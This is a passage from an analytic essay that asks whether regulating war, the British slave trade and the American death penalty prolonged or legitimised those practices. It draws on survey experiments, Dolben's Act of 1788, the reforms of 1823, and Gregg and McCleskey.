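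Another reviewer, the political scientist Mel Pavlik, asks why aggression should count as a worse sin than atrocity. Moyn seems to think the real evil of war is domination, which could continue even if nobody died. On that view, counting deaths isn't enough to decide whether the rules were worth having. But someone who thinks war is terrible mainly because it kills and maims people would see a war with few deaths as a large improvement, even if it goes on too long.

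### Does lawfulness raise support?

Survey experiments can test one step in Moyn's argument, whether people support an attack more when they hear that it was lawful.

*The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (Chilton 2015) tests whether public opinion pushes democracies to obey the laws of war. In the scenario, described in Chilton's poster *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, American aircraft are bombing rebels who have attacked the capital of an allied country, and the rebels take shelter in civilian homes. Chilton varied what people read about the situation and what the president decided to do, then asked whether they approved. He found qualified support for the idea that public opinion pushes democracies to comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. This concerns whether voters restrain their government, while Moyn's argument depends on whether lawful conduct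 wins the government more support.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace came closer with a September 2013 survey of about 2,000 American adults, described in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Some respondents read that the heads of the American armed forces considered drone strikes lawful or effective. Others read that the United Nations or Human Rights Watch disagreed, and a comparison group read nothing. The government's claims had little effect on support. Support fell by 6 to 8 per cent when the critics said that the strikes violated other countries' sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness lowered it about half as much.

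So official assurances of legality did not increase support for drone strikes, which is evidence against the idea that law makes the public more willing to support war. But the comparison group may have already assumed that the strikes were lawful, in which case the assurance added no new information. Kreps reported a similar result from another experiment on the site Good Authority. She varied what people read about the strikes' legal authorisation and their compliance with humanitarian law, and every version lowered support compared with the usual poll question. Most polls refer to "suspected terrorists" and leave out the legal questions. It seems that a government loses support when people hear that it has broken the rules, and gains little when they hear that it has followed them.

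Approval from outside works better. Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Kreps found that people saw drone strikes as more legitimate, and supported them more, when a body such as the United Nations had approved them. Hanchett (2022) notes in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* that France submits its strikes to the UN for approval and the United States typically does not. The finding is evidence that permission makes force more popular, but the permission is to use force at all, which is closer to *jus ad bellum* than to rules on conduct.

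The best support for Moyn comes from surveys about other people's wars. In experiments in France, Britain and the United States, average approval of foreign armies and rebels rose from about 0.35–0.40 to about 0.55–0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, when respondents learned that these forces obeyed humanitarian law. For rebels, part of the rise came from respondents thinking better of the rebels' cause. Suttner feared that people would infer a good cause from clean conduct in this way. The same respondents remained fairly unwilling to send their own troops to help.

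It is hard to tell how much of this law explains. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, surveyed 3,000 Americans and found that their preferences matched the core demands of humanitarian law even when nobody mentioned legality. Only the chance to save American soldiers overrode them. People who hear that an attack was lawful may just be learning that it spared civilians, which they would have wanted anyway. The surveys may also change the attitudes they measure. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, tested whether fictional scenarios about war crimes alter Americans' sensitivity to the rules.

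Surveys of this kind don't measure how long a war lasts. Linking public support to a war's length requires an assumption something like that of Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that "no president can do something repeatedly over a long term" without broad public support. Kreps and Wallace think a fall of 6 to 8 per cent would have left Americans much more evenly split over drones, but presidents have continued wars with less support than that.

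### Gaza

Moyn returned to the argument in May 2026, in an essay on Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In the first weeks, he writes, Joe Biden and other Western leaders put almost no limit on Israel's right to use force in self-defence and insisted only that it fight lawfully. He asks separately whether the laws of war made the war more legitimate, whether they prolonged it, and whether they distracted people from better ways to end it.

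He thinks the law had the opposite effect on legitimacy. Israeli officials claimed to be following it, but the scale of civilian death discredited the war and Israel itself in the eyes of much of the world. Israel's critics relied mainly on legal arguments, and South Africa's genocide case at the International Court of Justice added to the damage, whatever the court eventually decides.

Moyn's evidence on the war's length is more troubling. According to a news report, American policymakers had warned Israel that pressure to stop would build faster as the Palestinian death toll rose, and that a more targeted campaign "could go on for longer". The policymakers were making Tolstoy's argument, but they wanted the longer war. Moyn also notes that nearly half of the deaths came in the first four months and that the killing then slowed, though he does not claim that legal criticism slowed it.

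The officials may have been wrong about the pressure. Israel's campaign was far more destructive than the one they recommended and caused worldwide outrage, yet it lasted about two years. Tolstoy expected horror to end wars, but the fighting in Gaza continued despite it, which is why Moyn himself distinguishes discrediting a war from stopping it.

That leaves the charge of distraction. Moyn complains that hardly anyone discussed how far and how long self-defence allows a state to fight, and that the critics of Israel's conduct had no peace plan. He speculates that Biden's concern with keeping the war clean made him miss chances for a ceasefire. But Moyn admits that he can't say more attention to *jus ad bellum* would have made the world better, and that publicising violations can work as "an anti-war politics by other means".

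A defender of the laws of war could base an answer on that admission. Millions of people who disagreed about Israel's right to respond could still agree that it must not starve civilians, and the rules gave them a standard to appeal to. Without them, each government would have judged the bombing by whose side it was on. The defender could also argue that if restraint prolongs war because fewer deaths mean less pressure to stop, then giving up restraint means letting civilians die in the hope that enough deaths will end the fighting.

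Piperides, who wrote his 2025 thesis on humanitarian law with Gaza constantly in mind, would reject that choice. He divides humanitarians into those who want to abolish war and those who think this hopeless and try to regulate it, and he says the second group now dominates. Its lawyers, he argues, ask for more protection when they speak of the law's ideals and excuse civilian deaths when they speak of the necessities of war. While arguing about how people may kill, they stop asking why people kill. Jochnick and Normand had thought that even small limits on armies were worth having as steps towards ending war. Piperides disagrees, and wants anti-war movements to put their efforts into opposing war itself.

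His account of how lawyers talk is convincing, but it doesn't follow that activists have to choose. Moyn himself describes the movement against the Vietnam War as attacking both American atrocities and the war itself. Better rules could also answer part of Piperides's complaint. Haque has proposed, for example, that an army should not carry out an attack if it is unsure whether the attack would harm too many civilians. That would give the benefit of the doubt to civilians instead of the commander in wars already under way.

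Moyn wonders whether the era of at least pretending to fight humanely is ending. Before he took office, Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military, wrote a book attacking the idea of humane war. On Tolstoy's theory, a government that stops pretending should find it harder to go to war. But Hegseth's views did not keep the United States from joining Israel in what Moyn describes as a failed attempt to change the regime in Iran.

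## British limits on the slave trade before its abolition

The British slave trade, unlike war, has ended, so we can follow it from its first regulation to its abolition. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of captives British slave ships could carry, and in 1807 it banned the trade.

In 1787, campaigners in London, many of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the slave trade. According to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, the prime minister, William Pitt, ordered an official report on the trade in February 1788, and in May the Commons agreed to consider the question in its next session. Sir William Dolben led a group of MPs aboard a slave ship on the Thames that year, and argued that 10,000 people would die if Parliament waited. Thomas Clarkson, the society's chief investigator, recalled in *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition*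 (2010), a reprint of his 1808 account, that Dolben wanted to reduce the trade's miseries "while it lasted". Pitt supported Dolben's bill on condition that it was temporary.

### What Dolben's Act required

The Act, which pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* reproduces, limited the number of captives by a ship's registered tonnage, a rough measure of its volume. A ship could carry five captives for every three tons up to 201 tons, and one more for each ton above that. The master paid £30 for each person over the limit, and half went to whoever sued him first.

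The Liverpool slave ship *Brookes* measured 297 tons by one record, which gives:

201 × 5/3 + 96 × 1 = 335 + 96 = 431 captives

A separate limit allowed the ship no more than 258 males taller than four feet four inches. Abolitionists said she had once carried 609 people, so the Act would have cut that number by 29 per cent. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* says that James Jones, the city's biggest slave trader, had to carry nearly a quarter fewer people on his nine ships.

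No slave ship could leave a British port without a surgeon who had passed an examination at Surgeons' Hall. He had to keep a journal of the captives on board and of every death and its cause, and swear to its truth before a customs officer, who sent a copy to London. The state paid the master £100 and the surgeon £50 if no more than 2 per cent of the captives died between the ship's arrival in Africa and its arrival in the West Indies, and half as much if no more than 3 per cent died. On the *Brookes*, with 431 captives, they would have earned the full bounty if no more than eight died, and half of it if nine to twelve died.

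The Act also allowed owners to insure a "Cargo of Slaves" only against listed dangers such as shipwreck, fire, piracy and insurrection. In 1783 the owners of the slave ship *Zong* had gone to court to claim insurance money for more than 130 captives whom the crew had killed.

Finally, the Act appointed commissioners to work out what Parliament should pay merchants who lost money because of the new limits. The Act expired after a year, and Parliament kept renewing it until 1799, when it made a revised version permanent.

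### Whether to support it

John Hamilton, an MP who wanted abolition, opposed Dolben's bill because the House would "for the first time, sanction that most abominable traffic". Parliament had already sanctioned it in an Act of 1750, which called the trade to Africa very advantageous to Great Britain and necessary for supplying the colonies with slaves. But Hamilton was right that Dolben's Act did more than tolerate the trade. It allowed a customs officer to stop a ship that had no surgeon, but gave him no ground for stopping one that met its terms. It also offered public money to careful captains and to merchants whose profits fell.

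William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, feared that within a few years the public would come to see the trade as a business that needed better rules rather than as an injustice. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave and prominent abolitionist, supported the Act, which he could expect to help people crossing the Atlantic that autumn. Both positions made sense. The Act's expiry date partly addressed Wilberforce's concern, because the trade's defenders, as well as its critics, would have to return to Parliament each year.

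The traders fought the bill. Lord Penrhyn, an MP for Liverpool, said captains already had every reason to keep their captives alive, because they made their money by selling them. This argument fails even if captains cared only about profit, because a captain who crammed in fifty more people, and caused twenty more deaths by doing so, would still have thirty more to sell. Other defenders of the trade claimed, as Grotius had about prisoners of war, that slavery saved people whom their captors would have killed.

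Some slavers came to accept the rules. Spartacus Educational's *The 1788 Dolben Act* notes that the slave captain Hugh Crow approved of regulating the trade. He also opposed abolition, and Wilberforce had feared this combination of views.

### Deaths at sea

Mortality on British ships fell after the Act, but it had already been falling for a century. *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* (Sheridan 1983) reports that the Royal African Company lost 23.5 per cent of its captives in transit in the 1680s and about 10 per cent in 1734. The table adds figures from *Transoceanic Mortality* (Klein, Engerman and colleagues 2001), which measures deaths per month to account for voyage length.

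| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| British captives lost at sea (Sheridan) | 8.5% (1769–87) | 5.65% (1791–97) |
| British deaths per 1,000 captives per month (Klein and colleagues) | 61 (1751–75) | 36.5 (1776–1800) |
| French deaths per 1,000 captives per month (Klein and colleagues) | 44.2 (1751–75) | 63.8 (1776–1800) |

Sheridan gives an average death rate of about 4 per cent for the last decade of the legal trade. French ships make a useful comparison because they were not subject to the Act, and their death rate rose. But the later period begins twelve years before the Act, and British owners were also covering their hulls with copper, which made ships faster. Sheridan credits Parliament's rules, changes in ship design and quicker trading on the African coast. He thinks the most successful medical measures were inoculation against smallpox and citrus fruit against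 scurvy.

Economic historians disagree about how much the Act itself reduced deaths. *Determinants of Slave and Crew Mortality in the Atlantic Slave Trade* (Steckel and Jensen, 1985) studied 92 of the journals that surgeons kept under the Act between 1792 and 1796. While ships were loading, the chance of deaths from dysentery and similar diseases rose about tenfold as they filled with captives, but it levelled off above roughly 1.5 captives per ton. Unregulated ships had carried two or three per ton and the Act still allowed up to 1.67, so Steckel and Jensen thought the limit was too loose to save many lives. In the published version, *New Evidence on the Causes of Slave and Crew Mortality* (1986), they concluded that the Act "did little to reduce losses".

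Their journals all came from regulated ships, so they relied on other studies for evidence on ships carrying two or three captives per ton. *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality* (Solar and Duquette, 2017) showed that the standard database had badly mismeasured the size of ships before 1786. With corrected tonnages, more crowded British ships had higher mortality among captives before 1788, but there was no clear link afterwards. Solar and Duquette conclude that the Act restrained the worst British slavers.

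That goes a little further than their data support. Their data include fewer voyages from after 1788, and the estimate for those years is so imprecise that the effect of crowding may not have changed at all. When they accounted for copper hulls, mortality under the Act was about 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Act probably saved lives, though we can't say how many.

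Safer voyages don't reduce total deaths if the number of captives rises enough. By Sheridan's figures, Jamaica imported about 9,400 captives a year in the 1780s and 14,400 a year in the 1790s, a rise of 53 per cent. A rise of 50 per cent would have been enough to offset the fall in mortality from 8.5 to 5.65 per cent. So about as many people died on the way to Jamaica each year as before, and about 5,000 more arrived each year to be enslaved.

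It would be unfair to blame the Act for this, because a slave rebellion in 1791 had ruined the French colony of Saint-Domingue, Jamaica's main competitor in sugar, and Jamaican planters bought more slaves to replace its output. But the calculation shows that a rule about ships could do little for most of the trade's victims, whose suffering began before the voyage and continued after it.

The Act may also have changed who was on board. It set a lower maximum for tall males than for captives overall, so a captain could fill his ship only by adding women or children. World History Commons' *The Dolben's Act of 1788* says that the Act drew more children into the trade. The Act let captains carry more than two-fifths children, counting every five above that share as four captives, although the same source says that two-fifths was the maximum. Sheridan cites a sample of nearly 50,000 people landed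 in Jamaica between 1791 and 1798, of whom only 7 per cent were children, so any increase in children there was small.

### From limits to a ban

The best-known picture of the slave trade shows a ship carrying no more captives than Dolben's Act allowed. Abolitionists in Plymouth published a plan of the *Brookes* at the end of 1788, and the London committee soon issued its own version. The plan showed rows of bodies packed into the ship at its legal limit, which the caption gave as 454 captives, based on a tonnage of 320. Each man had a space six feet long and sixteen inches wide. If the abolitionists had drawn the ship with 609 people aboard, traders could have answered that Parliament had already dealt with the problem.

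The measurements came from a naval officer the government had sent to Liverpool to inspect slave ships. Official inquiries gave the abolitionists much of their other evidence. Thomas Trotter, surgeon on the *Brookes* before the Act, described conditions on board to a Commons committee in 1790. These inquiries grew out of the campaign for abolition, so they might well have taken place without Dolben's bill.

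Whether the sworn journals helped the case for abolition is less clear. They recorded deaths under oath, but the death rate was falling, which also suited the traders. The text of the permanent Act of 1799, available on pdavis.nl, includes the admission that "great Mortality has been found to occur among the Slaves". Abolitionists could quote that, but making the Act permanent also ended the yearly renewals.

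Meanwhile Parliament kept putting off abolition. The Commons rejected Wilberforce's bill in 1791. The next year Henry Dundas, the home secretary, persuaded the Commons to add the word "gradually" to Wilberforce's motion, and MPs then voted for the first time to end the trade. They set a deadline of 1796, but the Lords stalled and the deadline passed without abolition. Arniston House's *Henry Dundas and Abolition* (2021), a defence of Dundas from his family's historic home, argues that his amendment made the vote possible. Given the defeat in 1791, he may well have won votes that Wilberforce could not. But many MPs who voted for "gradually" did little when the deadline came.

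In 1797 Charles Ellis, an MP who owned Jamaican plantations, persuaded the Commons to ask the colonies to improve the treatment of slaves, so that births would eventually make imports unnecessary. Ellis proposed regulating plantations as an alternative to banning the trade, and Wilberforce opposed his proposal.

The breakthrough came in 1806 with a narrower ban, which stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and to territory captured in the war with France. The lawyer James Stephen helped to frame the bill, and a new government presented it as a way of weakening the enemy. It passed with little opposition. Historians disagree about how much of the trade it ended, with estimates as high as two-thirds. Parliament abolished the rest of the trade in the Act of 1807.

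By 1807, conditions on the voyage, which Dolben had sought to regulate, were no longer part of the argument. In the decisive Commons debate of 23 February, Hansard records one speaker saying that he no longer needed to prove the evils of the voyage. He added that everyone, including merchants and planters, now admitted that in Africa the trade depended on robbery, kidnapping and murder. Limiting the number of captives per ton could not have met that objection. So the rules had not stopped people from condemning the trade as a whole, although Wilberforce had feared in 1788 that they would.

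### The reforms of 1823

The Act of 1807 did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. In May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor in the Commons, moved that slavery "ought to be gradually abolished". He proposed to free all children born after a certain day, so that slavery would end when the people then enslaved had died.

George Canning, who led the government in the Commons, replaced Buxton's motion with resolutions for "ameliorating" the condition of the slaves. The reforms were meant to prepare them for freedom. Canning gave no date for that freedom, which would come when it was compatible with the slaves' well-being, the safety of the colonies and the interests of private property. Planters and merchants in London had already discussed similar reforms with ministers, and hoped the reforms would keep Parliament from going further.

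The colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, asked the colonies to stop the flogging of women, end the use of the whip in the fields, keep records of punishments, recognise slave marriages, accept slaves' evidence in court and let slaves buy their freedom. The government could impose most of these reforms on colonies it ruled directly, such as Trinidad, but Jamaica, Barbados and the other older colonies had their own assemblies, which slaveholders controlled. By 1830 none of those assemblies had adopted all the reforms. When abolitionists complained, ministers replied that the colonies needed more time.

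Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this approach in an 1824 pamphlet titled *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She wrote that slaveholders knew that contemplating gradual emancipation would "beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". She was criticizing the abolitionists' own policy as much as the government's. The national society, founded the year before, had "gradual" in its name, and planters could wait out most of what it asked for. Heyrick wanted people to stop buying slave-grown sugar and demand freedom at once. Women's anti-slavery societies took up her argument, and in 1830 the Birmingham society threatened to withhold its donation unless the national society changed its aim. The national society dropped "gradual" from its name that year.

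The reforms also helped cause a rebellion. In August 1823 enslaved people in the colony of Demerara heard that new instructions had come from London. The instructions were meant to regulate slavery, but many believed that the king had freed them and that their masters were hiding it, and thousands rebelled. Colonial forces killed or executed more than two hundred of them.

Official records helped the abolitionists more in these years than they had before 1807. From the 1810s the colonies had to register their slaves, to prevent the smuggling of new ones. Buxton used the returns to show that the enslaved population of the sugar colonies was shrinking. In the colonies it ruled directly, the government also appointed officials to protect slaves, and the abolitionists' newspaper printed these officials' reports of punishments.

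A much larger rebellion began in Jamaica in December 1831, and the authorities executed more than three hundred people. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed many of the parliamentary seats that planters and their allies had been able to buy. In 1833 Parliament passed an Act abolishing slavery in most of the empire from August 1834, but it made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". The Act's full title, in the text that Black Agenda Report reprints, lists compensation among its purposes. Slaveholders received £20 million, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

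### Two kinds of regulation

The dates alone don't support the conclusion that regulation helped to end the slave trade but delayed the end of slavery. The trade lasted nineteen years after Dolben's Act, while slavery lasted only eleven after Canning's resolutions. War with France, fear of revolution and changes of government affected the timing far more than any rule about surgeons or whipping. In both cases, a popular campaign forced Parliament to regulate and later won the ban, so abolition might have followed without any rules at all.

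There is better evidence of how politicians used the rules. Canning offered his reforms in place of Buxton's motion, and ministers cited them for years as a reason to wait. Pitt and Dolben had offered theirs as a stopgap while Parliament considered whether to abolish the slave trade. Dolben's Act also had an expiry date, and customs officers in British ports could enforce it. Canning left most of the enforcement to slaveholders. By the break-even calculation, rules that slaveholders mostly ignore can't make up for even a short delay in ending slavery.

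Yet it is unclear whether Canning's reforms delayed freedom for most enslaved people. Under Buxton's 1823 plan, adults who were already enslaved would have remained enslaved for life. The failure of the reforms helped convince abolitionists that gradual measures would not work, and the Act they won in 1833 covered adults as well as children.

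## The American death penalty since 1972

Britain regulated the slave trade first and banned it afterwards. In the United States, the Supreme Court stopped the death penalty in 1972 and let it resume four years later under new rules.

The death penalty was already declining in the 1960s. Lawyers at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, challenged death sentences across the country on every constitutional ground they could find, and by 1967 executions had stopped. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), five of the nine justices ruled that the existing laws, which let juries choose between death and prison without guidance, violated the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Juries sentenced only a few eligible defendants to death, and nobody could explain why they chose those few. Justice Potter Stewart compared receiving such a sentence to being struck by lightning.

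Only two justices thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional, so states could rewrite their death penalty laws. Within four years at least 35 had done so. Some made death mandatory for certain crimes, while others told juries what to consider, an approach known as guided discretion. In July 1976 the Court ruled on five of the new laws. It struck down the two that made death mandatory and upheld the three that guided the jury.

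### What guided discretion requires

In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), three U.S. Supreme Court justices explained how a state could meet the objections in *Furman*. The case was an appeal by Troy Gregg, who had robbed and killed two men after they picked him up hitchhiking in Florida.

Georgia's law divided the trial in two. The jury first decided only whether the defendant was guilty. If it convicted him, it heard further evidence on the sentence, including evidence that might have been unfair at the first stage, such as his criminal record. The jurors could impose death only if they found, beyond reasonable doubt, at least one of ten "aggravating circumstances" listed in the law, such as killing for money, killing a police officer or killing during another capital crime. They had to put this finding in writing. They could then consider anything else that counted for or against the defendant,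 such as his youth or emotional state. Even after finding an aggravating circumstance, they could always choose prison without giving a reason.

Georgia's supreme court automatically reviewed every death sentence. It asked whether prejudice had influenced the jury, whether the evidence supported the aggravating circumstance, and whether the sentence was out of line with those in similar cases. In Gregg's case, the judge put three aggravating circumstances to the jury. The jury found that he had killed during two armed robberies and that he had killed for the victims' money and car, but not that the murders were "outrageously and wantonly vile". The state court upheld his death sentences for the murders but overturned those for the robberies, partly because Georgia juries had rarely imposed death for robbery.

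In 1971 the US Supreme Court doubted that anyone could write workable standards for deciding when to impose a death sentence. The justices in *Gregg* answered that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws, had already done so. Its 1962 Model Penal Code listed eight aggravating and eight mitigating circumstances.

Gregg's lawyers called Georgia's changes cosmetic, and they were partly right. The state had not narrowed its definition of murder, and a single aggravating circumstance as common as robbery made a murderer eligible for death. Once the jury found one, it was nearly as free as before to choose the sentence. Prosecutors could still decide when to seek death and when to accept a plea. The justices replied that *Furman* did not forbid acts of mercy towards particular defendants. Later decisions prevented states from limiting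 the evidence a defendant could offer in his favour. This made sentencing more humane, but it also gave juries more reasons to treat similar murders differently.

### Rules that reassured

Carol and Jordan Steiker, law professors at Harvard and the University of Texas, attacked this system in *Sober Second Thoughts*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1995. They thought the Court had produced a body of law that constrained states very little, but was so large and intricate that it persuaded people judges had the death penalty under control. *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (Steiker and Steiker 2012) restates the argument and describes how the reassurance worked.

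*Gregg* held only that the Constitution did not forbid the death penalty, which is close to a weak permission. But the Steikers say that Americans often treat such a ruling as a kind of approval. The Court's continuing supervision weakened criticism of how states chose whom to execute. The Court reversed many death sentences over the next two decades, so people complained of too much regulation even though its requirements were modest. Governors also relied on the courts and spared far fewer condemned prisoners than before *Furman*, although the courts mostly reviewed procedure rather than whether a particular execution was just.

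The rules may have reassured jurors as well. Jurors who work through a list of legal factors can feel that the law determined the sentence, and if they know that judges will review it, they can feel that those judges will make the final decision. The Supreme Court recognised part of this danger in 1985, when it barred prosecutors from misleading jurors into thinking that an appeal court would decide afresh whether death was appropriate. In the 1990s, university researchers in the Capital Jury Project interviewed more than a thousand people who had served on capital juries. Most held the defendant or the law mainly responsible for the punishment, and few held the jury or themselves mainly responsible.

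These answers fit the Steikers' theory, but they don't show that guided discretion caused the attitude. Nobody interviewed a comparable group of jurors before 1972, and people who sentence a murderer to death have obvious reasons to hold him responsible under any system. The clemency figures are better evidence, because they changed after the courts took over, though governors also faced voters who were increasingly worried about crime.

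By 1995 American death rows held more than 3,000 people, about seven times as many as in 1976. The Steikers attributed the growth partly to regulation making the death penalty seem legitimate. But 35 states had passed new death penalty laws before the Court approved any of them, and violent crime had risen sharply. Anger at *Furman* and fear of crime are enough to explain why states revived the death penalty. Regulation more plausibly helped afterwards, by making judges and governors more comfortable with carrying it out.

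### Race and *McCleskey v. Kemp*

In 1978 a Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The Supreme Court's 1987 opinion, available on FindLaw, gives the study's raw figures.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
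|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 11 per cent of those charged with killing white people were sentenced to death, compared with 1 per cent of those charged with killing black people. White defendants were sentenced to death more often than black defendants (7 per cent against 4 per cent) because people mostly kill within their own race. The percentages imply that only about one in seven of the black defendants had a white victim, compared with about four in five of the white defendants.

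Murders of white victims might have differed in other ways, such as by involving robbery more often, so the researchers collected data on 230 variables. In one model that accounted for 39 nonracial variables, a defendant whose victim was white was still 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence. The defendant's own race made little difference in that model.

The Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove somebody in his own case had discriminated on purpose. The Court had accepted statistics as proof in disputes about hiring and jury selection, but Powell thought death sentences were different because each came from a separate jury weighing the facts of one crime. He also held that a state that kept a law with unequal results had discriminated only if it kept the law at least partly because of those results.

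This makes it almost impossible to challenge a pattern, since jurors rarely announce a racial motive and no single case can reveal the pattern. Powell also relied on *Gregg*, and on the safeguards the Court had added since, to reject the claim that Georgia's system was arbitrary. The Court was thus using its rules as a reason not to look further at the results, much as the Steikers later complained.

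The study is strong evidence that guided discretion had not made sentencing even-handed. It is weaker evidence about whether the rules had done any good, because answering that would require a comparison with sentencing under the old law. Much of the gap in the table appeared when prosecutors decided whether to seek death, before any jury heard the list of aggravating circumstances, which may partly explain why the rules did not close it.

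Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the cases in the Baldus study to their final outcomes and in 2019 found an even larger gap. People convicted of killing white victims were 17 times more likely to be executed than those convicted of killing Black victims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

### Rules that became expensive

The Steikers had explained why the death penalty was so secure shortly before death sentences began to fall steeply around 2000. They then changed their minds about where regulation was leading. Their 2012 article described how regulation was undermining the death penalty. Their 2016 book, *Courting Death*, treats the death penalty's revival in 1976 as what Harvard Magazine (2016) calls an experiment in regulation, which no other country had tried.

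The new rules created work for specialist lawyers. Before *Furman*, at most a few dozen lawyers nationwide specialised in fighting death sentences, and most defendants had a court-appointed generalist. By 2012 there were hundreds of specialists, who shared arguments and trained one another. Because a jury could now consider anything in a defendant's favour, a good defence meant investigating his whole life, including his schooling, illnesses and family. The American Bar Association's 2003 guidelines called for a team that included an investigator and a "mitigation specialist" to find this evidence.

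For most of American history, states executed people within weeks or months of the sentence. By 2012, appeals had stretched the wait to years or decades in states that regularly executed people, and some states had almost stopped executing anyone. The long wait weakened the claim that executions deter murder. It also gave defence lawyers time to prove, sometimes with new DNA tests, that some prisoners were innocent. Many of these prisoners would already have been executed under the old system.

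All this cost money. One estimate for California put the extra cost of keeping a prisoner on death row at $100,663 in 2010, or more than $71 million for its 713 condemned prisoners. Capital trials also cost far more than non-capital ones. Supporters of the death penalty had once argued that it was cheaper than life in prison. Opponents could now argue the opposite, and the expense gave prosecutors a practical reason not to seek death.

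This account is weakest on the spread of life sentences without parole, which the Steikers themselves consider probably the most important cause of the decline. These sentences gave jurors and prosecutors a way to keep a murderer in prison permanently without executing him. But states, including some with no death penalty, adopted them mainly because they wanted harsher sentences in general. A country without guided discretion could have made the same change. Falling crime might also explain some of the decline, although the Steikers point out that death sentences fell even as a proportion of murders.

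So regulation probably did not cause the whole decline, but it made each death sentence slower and more expensive, which gave prosecutors a good reason to use a tough alternative once they had one. Several states, including New Jersey, New Mexico, Illinois and Connecticut, repealed their death penalty laws, and the Steikers say that concern about cost had become one of the main reasons for such campaigns.

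### The American Law Institute withdraws its model

After some members asked it to oppose the death penalty, the American Law Institute reconsidered its own part in the system and commissioned a study from the Steikers. They reported that states had failed to make sentencing both consistent and responsive to each defendant's circumstances. They also described racial disparities, poor defence lawyers, the danger of executing innocent people and electoral pressure on judges. In October 2009 the Institute withdrew the death penalty section of its Model Penal Code because it considered the obstacles to running even a minimally adequate system too deep-rooted to remove.

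The Institute did not call for abolition. Its position was a compromise between members who wanted it to condemn the death penalty and others who did not want it to take a side. They could agree that the procedures had failed without agreeing on whether a state may ever execute a murderer. The Institute has no authority over states, so their laws stayed in force. But the justices in *Gregg* had cited its code to show that workable standards existed, and the Institute's later members no longer believed that the standards worked.

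A regulator can lose faith in a set of rules without opposing the practice itself, because a practice can be administered wrongly without being wrong in itself. Abolitionists would say that this distinction gives states permission to keep trying. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted to uphold the new laws in 1976, decided in 1994 that decades of failed attempts at regulation were enough and announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death".

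### Fewer sentences, more executions

Executions peaked at 98 in 1999 and then fell unevenly. JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024) reports that 2024 was the tenth year in a row with fewer than 30. The table's earlier figures for death sentences are the Steikers' averages, and the later ones come from Poggio's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* (2025) and JURIST's *US juries increasingly rejecting death penalty* (2025).

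| Period | New death sentences a year | Executions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 (average) | 314 | 44 |
| 2009–11 (average) | 98 | 47 |
| 2023 | 21 | 24 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 |
| 2025 | 22 | 47 |

In 2025, American courts had imposed 22 new death sentences by mid-December, 93 per cent fewer than the annual average for 1994–96. Executions, however, were slightly above their average for those years. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts 47, the most since 2009. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) notes that early reports gave 48 because they included some executions that states had scheduled but not yet carried out.

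In 2025, Florida executed 19 people, more than in any previous year. The other states together executed 28, only three more than the whole country had in 2024. In Texas, long the leading state for executions, judges set the fewest execution dates in at least three decades, according to Axios' *Texas' use of the death penalty declines* (2025).

The two columns can diverge because executions depend on sentences from many years earlier. The long appeals that protected condemned prisoners also left states with many of them, so a governor can pursue more executions even if juries have almost stopped recommending death. Florida has also made new death sentences easier to obtain by requiring, since 2023, only eight of twelve jurors to recommend death.

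In 2012 the Steikers thought the Supreme Court might soon abolish the death penalty, because the justices had begun to treat falling use of a punishment as evidence that it no longer met modern standards of decency. The Court has instead stopped restraining executions, and in 2025 it refused every request to delay one. Public support for the death penalty was then at 52 per cent, the lowest in fifty years according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). The Center is critical of how states run the death penalty, but WBHM's *Executions nearly double in 2025 due to dramatic rise in Florida* (2025) says it takes no position on the punishment itself.

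### Why the effect changed over time

American states had reformed the death penalty many times before 1972 without endangering it. They limited it to fewer crimes, moved executions behind prison walls, and replaced hanging with the electric chair or lethal gas. Some supporters favoured private executions because they feared that ugly public ones would turn people against the death penalty. The Steikers quote a historian who says some later abolitionists saw this as a "bad bargain".

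Minnesota went especially far in concealing executions, but this helped protect the death penalty only until newspapers reported a botched hanging. An 1889 law required executions to take place in private before dawn. Almost two decades later, a sheriff misjudged the length of a rope, and his deputies had to hold up William Williams while he strangled. Three newspapers published the story, which the law prohibited, and paid fines. The governor then recommended abolition, and the legislature voted for it in 1911.

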